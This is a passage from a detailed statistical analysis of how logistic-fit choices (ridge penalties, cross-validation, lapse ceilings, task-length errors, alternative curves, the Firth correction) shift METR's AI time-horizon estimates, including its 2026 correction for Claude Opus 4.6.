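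After a blogger, W. D., called the default a bad idea, the statistician Andrew Gelman defended having one in *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn* (2019), though he agreed that users should rescale their predictors first and that software should make its defaults obvious. A penalty with C = 1 is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gelman considered this reasonable for rescaled predictors and safer than no penalty, which causes problems with separation. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) had earlier proposed rescaling every non-binary predictor to a standard deviation of 0.5 as part of the method, so that the prior always refers to the same unit.

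Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, objected to that rescaling in an exchange that Gelman published with the post. A predictor's standard deviation depends on which cases a study includes, so the strength of the penalty does too. Greenland preferred a much weaker default, equivalent to perhaps two observations, and priors stated in real units such as milligrams of a drug. He also worried that users would defend their results by saying they had used an accepted default. One commenter went further and wanted the software to return an error unless the user supplied a prior, just as a fluid mechanics program should not guess the viscosity.

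Greenland's objection is especially strong for time horizons, because suites such as METR's include many tasks that take seconds. If an analyst rescales log task length in the two-length example to a standard deviation of 1 and keeps C = 1, the 50% horizon is 55 hours. Adding 40 successful runs on 3.5-second tasks should not change a strong AI model's estimated horizon, because such tasks are trivial for it. With length measured in plain doublings, the estimate is 47 hours with or without the added runs. But those runs raise the standard deviation of log length from 1.15 doublings to 5.24, which makes the penalty in the rescaled fit about 21 times stronger and raises the estimated horizon to about a thousand years. A doubling of task length is a natural unit that means the same thing in every suite, so analysts don't need to derive a unit from the sample. The objection doesn't undermine Gelman's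 point about separation, since Greenland agreed that even very weak priors prevent infinite slopes.

### Tuning C by cross-validation

W. D. also complained that tutorials leave C at its default without tuning it. Analysts usually tune C by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, fit the rest with each of several values of C, see which fit best predicts the part set aside, and repeat with other parts. Šinkovec and colleagues showed that this often works badly in small or sparse data sets.

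The paper begins with two invented data sets of 100 observations each, which differ in a single outcome. In both, the predictor is 0 for 20 observations and 1 for the other 80, and the event occurs in 9 of those 80. Among the 20 observations at 0, the event never occurs in the first data set, which is therefore separated, and occurs once in the second. Leave-one-out cross-validation selected the weakest available penalty for the first data set, equivalent to C = 1,000,000, and the strongest for the second, equivalent to C = 0.01.

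In the first data set, an unpenalized fit predicts the 20 event-free observations perfectly, and any penalty makes those predictions worse while improving the others only slightly. In the second, holding out the one event leaves 19 observations without any, so a lightly penalized fit gives the event a probability near zero, which produces a huge loss on the held-out observation. Only a very large penalty reduces that loss. The resulting slope was 0.06, although the process that generated the data had a slope of 1. A moderate penalty fixed in advance gave slopes of 1.54 for the first data set and 0.65 for the second.

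If an AI model fails one very short task, that single odd result can dominate the choice of C, much as in the second data set. The problem is worse in the two-length example because holding out the only failure leaves all successes. The unpenalized intercept then drives every prediction to 100%, and the loss on the failure is infinite for any C.

The larger part of the study was a simulation of 72 scenarios, each with 1,000 data sets of 100 to 500 observations. Because the true coefficients were known, the best penalty for each data set could be calculated and compared with the one that tuning chose. The two penalties were mostly negatively correlated. When chance made a predictor look stronger than it was, tuning chose a weak penalty, although a strong one would have helped most in those cases.

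Šinkovec and colleagues chose a penalty beforehand by assuming, with 95 percent confidence, that an increase of one standard deviation in a predictor would multiply the odds by between ¼ and 4. This translates to C = 0.5. The penalty gave smaller errors in the coefficient they studied than either tuning or the Firth correction. Its advantage was less clear for predictions, where cross-validation handled irrelevant predictors better. The results for coefficients are the better guide for a horizon fit, because it has only one predictor, and a relevant one. These results don't justify the default of C = 1, because Šinkovec and colleagues chose their penalty for a stated unit and a stated range of plausible effects.

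Anyone who does tune C on AI test results should at least hold out whole task families, as METR did when it compared different curves. Otherwise near-copies of a task end up on both sides of the split, and the held-out results become too easy to predict. Even then, cross-validation can only score predictions at task lengths the suite contains. In the two-length example, the curves with slopes of 1 and 2 fit the four 16-hour runs about equally well, yet one 50% horizon is 1.7 times the other.

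## What METR's penalty did to its published estimates

For almost a year, METR fitted its time horizons with a ridge penalty (C = 10) that its published formula did not include. On March 3, 2026, METR raised C to 100,000, which cut the strongest AI models' 50% horizons by up to a fifth.

### How long the penalty had been there

The penalty almost certainly dates from METR's first time horizon paper. In the March 2025 version, Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and tested how much their choices affected the date. One setting they varied was a "regularization parameter between 0.01 and 0.2". If that parameter is 1/C, the range corresponds to C from 100 down to 5, which includes the 10 that METR used.

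The researchers therefore knew about the penalty and had checked that the trend in horizons was not sensitive to it. Their conclusion was reasonable at the time, because the longest horizon in that version of the paper was 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a horizon has many tasks on both sides, a curve that is too shallow barely changes the estimate. The same penalty distorted estimates more as AI models approached the end of the suite, so the 2025 check was a poor guide to the penalty's effect in 2026.

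METR's results page lists the change in one line, as the correction of "a regularization mistake". METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions describes the mistake in more detail but does not explain how it was discovered. The note also calls pulling the slope toward zero "not well motivated", so METR objected to the penalty itself as well as to the mismatch with its formula.

### What the correction changed

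The largest fall METR reports for a recent AI model is 20 percent, which means the penalty had made that model's horizon 25 percent too long. 80% horizons rose most for earlier AI models, because theirs are well below the pivot length, while a very strong AI model's 80% horizon is close to it.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case. METR added it to the chart on February 20, 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later, the correction reduced this to about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The more exact figure is 11 hours 59 minutes.

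The corrected 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. This figure is calculated from METR's table of estimated horizons if task lengths had no measurement noise. In that table, the adjusted 80% horizon is 1 hour 16 minutes, 9 percent above the unadjusted one, and 76 minutes divided by 1.09 is 69.7 minutes. The adjusted 50% horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36 percent below the unadjusted one. The same method therefore gives an unadjusted 50% horizon of 11 hours 56 minutes, which is within three minutes of the correct value.

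The uncorrected 80% horizon was reportedly about 1 hour 3 minutes. Unlike the other three figures, this one is unconfirmed.

### Where the two curves cross

We can use these four horizons to reconstruct both curves and test the claim that a penalty turns a curve about its pivot length. These calculations are ours, not METR's. A curve's log-odds fall by 1.386 between its 80% and 50% horizons, so its slope is 1.386 divided by the number of doublings between them.

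| | With the penalty | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 14.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour 3 minutes (unconfirmed) | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 3.79 | 3.36 |
| Slope per doubling | 0.366 | 0.412 |

The penalized slope is 11 percent lower. To find where the curves cross, write x for log₂ of the task length in hours and set the two log-odds equal:

0.3660 × (3.8580 − x) = 0.4123 × (3.5850 − x)

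The numbers 3.8580 and 3.5850 are log₂ of 14.5 and 12. The two curves cross at x = 1.43, a task length of 2.7 hours, where both predict 71 percent success. The corrected 50% horizon is 2.2 doublings above that point and the corrected 80% horizon is 1.2 doublings below it, so the penalty lengthened the 50% horizon by 21 percent and shortened the 80% horizon by only 10 percent.

Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so the test is whether these cross near the pivot length. Calculating the exact pivot length would require METR's task-level data, but the hypothetical suite used earlier to illustrate it is a fair substitute. About 18 percent of the suite's tasks last 8 hours or more, compared with 19 percent of METR's tasks when the software atomic actions are excluded. The suite's pivot length is 2.6 hours for the corrected curve and 2.3 hours for the penalized one, close to the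 2.7 hours at which the lines cross.

The crossing point is sensitive to the uncorrected 80% horizon, which is unconfirmed. The curves would cross at 3.3 hours if that horizon were 60 minutes, and at 2.0 hours if it were 66 minutes. It is safer to predict it from the other three horizons and a pivot between 2.3 and 2.6 hours, which under the rule gives 63 to 65 minutes. The reported 63 minutes fits, although a value a few minutes higher or lower would not have refuted the rule.

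### The penalty was much stronger than C = 10 suggests

METR set C = 10, which makes the penalty ten times weaker than scikit-learn's default would be on the same data. The penalty's effect also depends on the total weight of the data, and the weights that METR describes cannot account for an 11 percent cut in the slope.

The only scaling METR mentions for its family weights is the square-root rule. No family has more than 20 tasks, so the weights for the whole suite must add up to between 106 and 134, whatever the exact family sizes.

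For a curve like Opus 4.6's on the hypothetical suite, the information I in the earlier formula for the cut in the slope, 1/(1 + C × I), is about 0.9 times the total weight. The two ways of scaling the weights then give very different results:

| Total weight | Cut in slope at C = 10 | Effect on a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 0.1% | about 1 minute longer |
| 1 | 10% | about 2 hours longer |

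METR's correction shortened the horizon by two and a half hours, so its code must have scaled the weights to add up to roughly 1, or done something equivalent. METR's note gives the penalty as β², whereas scikit-learn uses ½β². If the code did use β², the cut would be 18 percent in the second row and 0.2 percent in the first, which leads to the same conclusion. With the weights METR describes, the penalty was equivalent to a C between 0.07 and 0.10, at least ten times stronger than scikit-learn's default.

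The error would have grown quickly as horizons lengthened if METR had not corrected it. We refitted the curve on the hypothetical suite with C = 10, weights summing to 1 and a true slope of 0.6. The fit estimated a horizon of about 21 hours for an AI model with a true horizon of 16 hours, and about 165 hours for one with a true horizon of 60 hours.

METR kept the penalty in its code, at C = 100,000, because that was simpler than removing it. Even with weights that sum to 1, the penalty now changes a 12-hour horizon by less than a second. It may still help in bootstrap samples that are separated.

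### The error was small beside the interval

METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to the near-saturation of the benchmark. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, whereas the penalty had lengthened the estimate by a factor of 1.2. On a log scale, the correction was about one thirteenth of the interval's width.

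The news site AIgazine reported the interval's original limits as six hours and nearly 98 hours, so the correction also cut the lower limit by about an eighth and the upper limit by a third. This pattern fits the pivot rule. If the slope falls by 11 percent with the pivot at 2.7 hours, a horizon of 5.3 hours becomes 5.8 hours and one of 66 hours becomes 99. The match is this close partly by luck, because the limits come from different resampled copies of the data, each with its own curve and pivot.

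The correction hardly mattered for judging what Opus 4.6 could do in February 2026. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and gave more weight to the results on the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four of them in all six runs. The penalty does not affect these counts, but the selection of the 19 tasks depends on task lengths that are mostly estimates.

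The penalty's error was more serious for comparisons between AI models than the wide interval suggests. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every AI model's horizon together. Such shared errors partly cancel when one model's horizon is divided by another's. The penalty instead shortened weak models' horizons and lengthened strong models' horizons, which exaggerated the progress between them.

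### The 35 percent figure is about something else

In the same note, METR reports that other reasonable ways of relating success to task length lower recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 35 percent. This reduction is larger than the penalty's effect and easy to mistake for it, but METR measured it from the corrected fits, so it is separate from the old penalty. Taking 35 percent off the original 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would therefore start from the wrong estimate.

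*Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, an article by the software company MindStudio, wrongly attributes the 35 percent to the penalty. It also claims that a fit with one slope for all AI models, which it presents as more valid, would raise the published horizons by that amount, but for Opus 4.6 that fit lowers the horizon. METR's table of noise-adjusted results implies a shared-slope estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30 percent below the corrected 11 hours 59 minutes.

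## Other causes of a slope that is too shallow

Even without the ridge penalty, METR's curve for a strong AI model is probably too shallow. Occasional failures on easy tasks and errors in the recorded task lengths both flatten it. For an AI model near the top of the suite, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon and usually a shorter 80% horizon, as it did with the penalty. Curves of other shapes handle failures on easy tasks better, but most need more long tasks than METR had.

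### Failures on easy tasks

A logistic curve that falls steeply around its 50% horizon predicts almost certain success on much shorter tasks. If the AI model fails one of those tasks, the log-likelihood drops sharply.

| Predicted success | Contribution of one failed run |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 90% | −2.30 |
| 98% | −3.91 |
| 99.9% | −6.91 |

One failure on a task with a 99.9% predicted chance of success adds about as much to the loss as ten failures at 50%. Lowering the prediction from 99.9% to 98% reduces the loss by 3.00 for each failure and increases it by 0.019 for each success, so it improves the fit unless there are more than about 156 successes for every failure. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so the main way to lower predictions on short tasks without lowering them on long ones is to flatten it.

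METR measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved some results and worsened none, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from 0.41 per doubling to roughly 0.65. No other AI model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

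A better record can shorten a horizon because a failure affects the fit in two ways. It lowers average success, which moves the curve down and shortens the horizon. If the failed task is shorter than the pivot length, the failure also flattens the curve, which lengthens any horizon above the pivot. For a small change, the flattening outweighs the drop when

(x̃ − x)(log₂ h − x̃) > s²

Here x is the log length of the failed task, x̃ is the log of the pivot length, and s² is the variance of log task length, with the same p(1 − p) weights as the pivot. For a curve like Opus 4.6's on the hypothetical suite used earlier, the horizon is 2.2 doublings above the pivot and s² is 6.2. A failure therefore lengthens the estimated horizon if the task is more than 2.8 doublings below the pivot, that is, shorter than about 22 minutes.

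If the suite's total weight is 120, failing one run in eight on a 1-minute task of weight 1 raises the 12-hour horizon by about 15 minutes. Failing one run in eight on an 8-hour task lowers it by about the same amount.

METR's experiment does not show that 9 hours is the correct answer. The failures on short tasks are real and matter to anyone who needs a reliable AI model, but they are poor evidence of where success falls to 50%. Some may not reflect the AI model's ability at all, since a broken or unfair task causes failures however short it is. METR warned in January 2026 that if such tasks capped every score at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every AI model would be zero.

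### A ceiling below 100 percent

One remedy is to multiply the curve's predicted probability of success by a number slightly below 1, which keeps every prediction below that number. METR tried 0.995. With that ceiling, a failed run adds at most 5.30 to the log loss, and once a prediction is close to the ceiling, steepening the curve further adds almost nothing. Without a ceiling, the loss from a failure on an easy task keeps growing in proportion to the slope.

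Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has long had the same problem. A person who can plainly see a flash may blink or press the wrong button. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, called such errors lapses. When guessing cannot produce a correct answer, their formula for the chance of success is

(1 − λ) F(x)

where F is an ordinary S-shaped curve and λ is the lapse rate. Their simulations showed that assuming λ = 0 can seriously bias both the threshold and the slope. They estimated λ along with the other parameters but confined it to between 0 and 6 percent. METR's ceiling is the same formula with λ fixed at 0.5 percent, a value suggested by research in which people failed trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. METR says it did not consider the exact choice carefully.

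This ceiling had little effect on Opus 4.6. Figures that METR published for a different purpose imply that the ceiling shortened the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 11 hours 10 minutes and lengthened the 80% horizon from 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 17 minutes. The allowance of half a percentage point is probably too small to matter, because the ordinary curve for Opus 4.6 already predicts failure on 2 percent of 1-minute tasks and 9 percent of 15-minute tasks.

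A lower ceiling can have a much larger effect. In the two-length example (40 runs at 1 hour and 3 successes in 4 runs at 16 hours), suppose that one of the 1-hour runs had failed. The estimated horizon then depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.64 | 52 hours |
| 99.5% | 0.69 | 49 hours |
| 99% | 0.76 | 44 hours |
| 98% | 1.02 | 35 hours |
| 97.5% | infinite | 16 hours |

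A ceiling of 97.5 percent fully accounts for the failure, so the slope is infinite again. An analyst who picks a ceiling by hand can therefore move the horizon about as much as one who picks C by hand. Estimating the ceiling from the data would be better, but it requires many varied easy tasks. For comparison, METR thinks that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contained.

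### Errors in task length

METR's fit treats rough estimates of task length as exact. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging several human times reduces the error, but this isn't possible for a task that has only an expert's estimate.

Random errors in recorded task length flatten the curve because they mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length. An AI model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 completes 77 percent of 1-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. Suppose that half the tasks at each recorded length really take a quarter of that time and half take four times as long. The tasks recorded as 1 hour are then a mixture of 15-minute tasks, with 92 percent success, and 4-hour tasks, with 50 percent, so average success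 is 71 percent. On the tasks recorded as 16 hours, it is 29 percent. The slope through these two averages is 0.44.

The 50% horizon stays at 4 hours in this example only because the two recorded lengths are equally far from it. When an AI model's horizon is near the longest tasks in the suite, the recorded lengths aren't balanced around it in this way. The longest recorded lengths are also more likely to be too long than too short, because few tasks are that long and a large overestimate can put a shorter task among them. If an expert rates a 6-hour task at 20 hours, an AI model that completes it gets credit for a 20-hour task.

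For a straight-line regression, there is a simple formula for the flattening. Random errors multiply the slope by

1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the recorded values)

On the hypothetical suite, log task lengths have a standard deviation of 3.1 doublings, or a variance of 9.7. If 66 of the 162 tasks have only an expert's estimate and the rest have three successful human times each, METR's error estimates give an average error variance of about 1.2. The slope would then be about 12 percent too shallow, and correcting it would lower a 12-hour horizon to about 10 hours. Logistic fits follow the formula only approximately. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally large at all task lengths, but humans timed few of METR's longest tasks, so the effect is probably larger for a strong AI model.

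As a check, METR lowered every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8 hours. This shortened recent AI models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent, but some stayed above 8 hours. METR took this as a sign that extreme overestimates of the longest tasks were not producing the long horizons. The inference is reasonable for those tasks, but the cap does not correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task recorded as 6 hours.

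### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Analysts can't remove the errors in recorded task lengths, so they add more, measure how the horizon changes, and extrapolate the trend back to zero error.

METR first estimated the errors already present. On a natural log scale, it put their standard deviation at 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human times and at 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. It treated the software atomic actions as exact. It then added random errors with λ times the existing variance, made 200 noisy copies of the data for each value of λ, refitted the curve to every copy, and fitted this trend to the results:

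noisy horizon / observed horizon = e^(bλ)

The total error variance is 1 + λ times the original, so λ = −1 means perfectly measured lengths. The adjusted horizon is therefore the observed horizon times e^(−b). For Opus 4.6, the adjustment shortened the horizon by 36 percent, which implies a b of 0.45. By the same trend, doubling the error variance would lengthen the horizon by 57 percent. But the simulations varied widely around this trend. With the error variance doubled, 95 percent of the results ranged from no change to a horizon 150 percent longer.

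METR repeated the procedure with other curves. The unadjusted figures below, except the first 50% horizon, are calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, unadjusted | 50% horizon, adjusted | 80% horizon, unadjusted | 80% horizon, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
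| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |

Across the four fits, the longest unadjusted 50% horizon is 1.4 times the shortest. Adjusting for errors in task length reduces that ratio to 1.15, so much of the disagreement between the fits may come from how each responds to those errors. The closer agreement doesn't show that the adjustment is the right size, because all four fits rely on the same estimate of the errors.

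On the private tasks alone, the adjustment shortened the logistic fit's 50% horizon by 26 percent, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Overall, METR judges that errors in task length could account for 25 to 40 percent of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under the ordinary logistic fit. For frontier AI models in general, METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the adjustment hardly changed 50% horizons but consistently raised 80% horizons.

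The errors may be larger than METR assumed. Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, recalled in an online comment hearing that, for some tasks with both estimates and human times, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the human times. METR's assumed error of 1.05 implies 70 percent. Korenblit fitted a Bayesian model that allows for errors in task length and found that little changed when he raised the assumed error for estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 to match Barry's recollection. METR's SIMEX result would change more. If all the error variances grew in the proportion implied by raising 1.05 to 1.25, the same trend would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 47 percent instead of 36.

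Other checks suggest that these errors matter less. METR reports that adding independent random noise to the human times had minimal impact in the original paper, but that analysis covered AI models with horizons of an hour or less, for which SIMEX also shows little effect. ErnestScribbler found that carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons widened their confidence intervals by only 14 percent, but a wider interval does not correct an estimate that is too high on average.

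Errors that all go in the same direction are a separate problem because they don't average out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's practice of discarding failed human attempts, for example, makes horizons too short, so the SIMEX result doesn't completely correct for task length.

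### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, the curve would still be fairly shallow, because some 1-hour tasks are much harder for an AI model than others. This variation flattens the curve in the same way as errors in length, but it is a real feature of the tasks. Whether to remove its effect depends on what the horizon is meant to measure.

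Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes two meanings of 80% success. An AI model might have an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for its length, or a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because, at that level, hard tasks lower average success more than easy ones raise it. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and are about ten times too long for random ones.

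Barry replied that METR's ordinary fit should already come close to the random-task meaning. This seems right, since METR fits each curve to results on all tasks without separating out their difficulty. Barry also pointed out that Moss used a single number for the spread in difficulty, which would include errors in the expert estimates too. Some of the tenfold gap may therefore be measurement error, and correcting for that error raises 80% horizons.

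### Other curve shapes

METR also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Several of them reduce the influence of easy failures:

- The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(z)/π, has much thicker tails than the logistic. Suppose both curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons. At a task length five times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is, the logistic predicts 0.1 percent failures and the Cauchy predicts 4.6 percent.
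- Least squares minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success instead of maximising the likelihood. For a single run, a failure at 99.9% then costs four times as much as one at 50%, rather than ten times.
- A beta-binomial fit, which METR combined with the ceiling, allows for agreement between runs on the same task. METR set the correlation between them at 0.1, so eight runs still count as nearly five independent ones.

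The most flexible methods assume no particular formula. A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. LOESS fits short straight lines to neighbouring data, and a monotone spline joins smooth pieces into a curve that never rises. Isotonic regression requires only that predicted success never rise with task length.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. Most alternatives gave a 50% horizon that was shorter than the logistic's, by up to 35 percent, and many gave a longer 80% horizon. Other AI models' horizons generally varied less.

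The Weibull curve is different because it comes from a theory of how AI models fail. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time that a task requires. The success rate then halves each time task length increases by one 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is always 32 percent of the 50% horizon. This curve has one free parameter where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted the early data about as well. The 80% horizon was 25 percent of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is reasonably close to 32 percent, but it is only 10 percent for Opus 4.6.

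The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter κ that lets the failure rate change with task length. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a smaller κ gives a rate that declines as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a later analysis found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models, and Ord concluded in 2026 that their failure rates probably decline. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.50 before the SIMEX adjustment and 0.66 after it, so errors in task length may explain part of the apparent decline. Differences in difficulty could explain more of it, as Ord noted in 2025.

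Under both the Weibull and the logistic curve, the chance of failure on very short tasks shrinks as a power of task length. Failures on easy tasks therefore affect the two fits in much the same way, which helps explain why the Weibull 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is only 7 percent shorter than the logistic one.

### How far the data can decide between them

METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results. The logistic fit with one slope for all AI models did best. LOESS, the Weibull and most of the other logistic fits did about equally well, so there was little basis for choosing among them.

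*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) compares isotonic regression with the logistic fit on 18 AI models released up to December 2025. In five-fold cross-validation, isotonic regression had 8% lower squared error and 2% lower log-loss. The comparison may have favoured isotonic regression, the more flexible curve, if tasks from the same family were split across folds. Better prediction across the whole suite also doesn't guarantee a more accurate horizon estimate, since most of the tasks are far from the length at which a strong AI model's success rate falls to 50%.

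A logistic fit uses results at every length to locate the 50% horizon, so a failure on a 5-minute task can move it. Isotonic regression and rolling averages avoid this by relying on tasks near the 50% crossing, but there are few of those for Opus 4.6. Isotonic curves also fall in steps, so a small change in the data can make the horizon jump. Gulyas reduces the jumps by using the median curve from many resampled copies of the data. When METR combined LOESS with SIMEX, some of the noisy copies gave curves that never fell to 50%, so they had no 50% horizon.

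METR would prefer a spline that never rises, but said in January 2026 that it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the curve's shape from all the AI models together, which is one way around this limit. Their curves bend to follow a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, but for the strongest AI models they nearly match a shared-slope logistic fit.

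METR defends its estimates mainly by arguing that reasonable changes generally leave them inside the published intervals. For Opus 4.6, even the 35 percent reduction gives 7 hours 47 minutes, well above the lower limit of 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes). But combining changes can move the estimate just below that limit. With private tasks only and the SIMEX adjustment, the Weibull fit gives 5 hours 13 minutes and the logistic fit with a ceiling gives 5 hours 9 minutes.

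The interval also does little to guard against bias, because it mainly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. Most of the changes METR tried shortened Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and the SIMEX-adjusted estimates on the full suite are all between about 7 and 8 hours. For a single estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon on these tasks, a number below 12 hours would be better, with an interval at least as wide as METR's.

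## What the Firth correction does to a horizon

The Firth correction is a penalty that removes most of the small-sample bias from a logistic curve's intercept and slope. Evaluators don't have to choose its strength, it doesn't depend on the unit of task length, and it gives a finite slope even when the data are separated. These properties make it attractive for fitting AI test results, though evaluators don't seem to have used it on AI capability curves. Its main weakness here is that it corrects the intercept and slope but not necessarily their ratio, which is the horizon.

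### Correcting the equations instead of the answer

Maximum likelihood finds the curve by solving two equations:

Σ(y − p) = 0 and Σ(y − p)x = 0

Here y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, p is the predicted chance of success, and x is log₂ of the task length. The two sums make up the score, which averages zero over many samples at the true coefficients. The estimates are still biased because the score is a curved function of the coefficients.

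One remedy is to calculate the leading part of this bias and subtract it from the estimate. That fails on separated data, where the estimate is infinite. In *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (1993), the statistician David Firth changed the equations instead. As Potts and colleagues note, shifting the score by a small amount shifts the estimate by that amount divided by the Fisher information. Firth chose the shift that cancels the leading bias. For a logistic fit, the equations become

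Σ[y − p + k(½ − p)] = 0 and Σ[y − p + k(½ − p)]x = 0

where k is the run's leverage, which measures how strongly the run influences its own prediction. In the notation used for the ridge penalty,

k = p(1 − p) × [1/T + (x − x̃)²/I]

T is the sum of p(1 − p) over all runs, x̃ is the log of the pivot length, and I is the information about the slope. The new term has the same effect as adding k/2 successes and k/2 failures at each run's task length. The leverages k in a two-coefficient fit sum to 2, so the correction adds one success and one failure in total, however many runs there are. For an AI model with a 60-hour horizon on the hypothetical suite, about 44 percent of these added results fall on tasks of 8 hours or more, which make up 18 percent of the suite.

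Solving the new equations is equivalent to maximizing

log-likelihood + ½ ln(T × I)

The product T × I is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and Bayesian statisticians call this penalty the Jeffreys prior. The penalty also keeps the slope finite. As the curve steepens, its predictions approach 0 or 1 everywhere except perhaps at one task length. The information about the slope then approaches zero, and its logarithm falls without limit. The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so it cannot offset this drop.

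Heinze and Schemper proposed the method for separated data in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression* (2002), where they call it an ideal solution. They conjectured that its estimates are always finite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018) proved this for any data set without redundant predictors in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. A horizon fit meets that condition if the suite has at least two different task lengths.

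Changing the unit of x multiplies I by a constant, which adds a constant to the penalty and does not change the best curve. A Firth fit therefore gives the same horizon for any base of the logarithm, unlike a ridge fit.

### The two-length example with the correction

When all tasks have one of two lengths, the leverages at each length sum to 1. The correction therefore adds half a success and half a failure to each group, and the fit can be done on paper. In the two-length example, the 40 successes and no failures at 1 hour become 40.5 and 0.5, with log-odds of ln 81, or 4.39. The 3 successes and 1 failure at 16 hours become 3.5 and 1.5, with log-odds of 0.85. The two lengths are four doublings apart, so

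slope = (4.39 − 0.85)/4 = 0.89

horizon = 2^(4.39/0.89) = 31 hours

Unlike the maximum likelihood horizon, the corrected one responds to the success rate on the long tasks:

| Successes in 4 runs at 16 hours | Maximum likelihood horizon | Firth slope | Firth horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anywhere from 1 to 16 hours | 1.65 | 6.3 hours |
| 1 | 16 hours | 1.31 | 10 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 1.10 | 16 hours |
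| 3 | 16 hours | 0.89 | 31 hours |
| 4 | anywhere above 16 hours | 0.55 | 256 hours |

The data in the bottom row contain no failures, so the 256-hour horizon comes entirely from the number of runs in each group. Eight successes in eight runs at 16 hours would raise it to about 2,450 hours, and forty in forty would give a flat curve with no horizon. A finite slope therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful horizon.

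The top row shows the steepest slope the method can return for this set of runs, 1.65. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a given design allows only a finite number of possible estimates, so if the true slope is steep enough, the usual confidence intervals will never contain it, whatever their nominal level.

### The pull toward one half

The corrected curve in the example predicts 98.8 percent success at 1 hour and 70 percent at 16 hours, compared with the observed 100 and 75 percent. Both predictions are closer to one half than the observed rates because half of the added results are failures. The curve's predicted successes total 42.3, but the AI model had 43. With a ridge penalty and an unpenalized intercept, the two totals always match.

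*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with 105 people. A rare outcome occurs in 5 of the 100 people without a risk factor and in 1 of the 5 with it. Maximum likelihood reproduces these rates of 5 and 20 percent. The Firth correction gives 5.44 and 25 percent, which raises the average predicted rate from 5.71 to 6.38 percent. For a strong AI model the rare outcome is failure, so the correction overstates how often the model fails.

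Puhr and colleagues offer two repairs:

- FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps the Firth slope and refits the intercept by maximum likelihood. In their example it predicts 4.86 and 22.82 percent.
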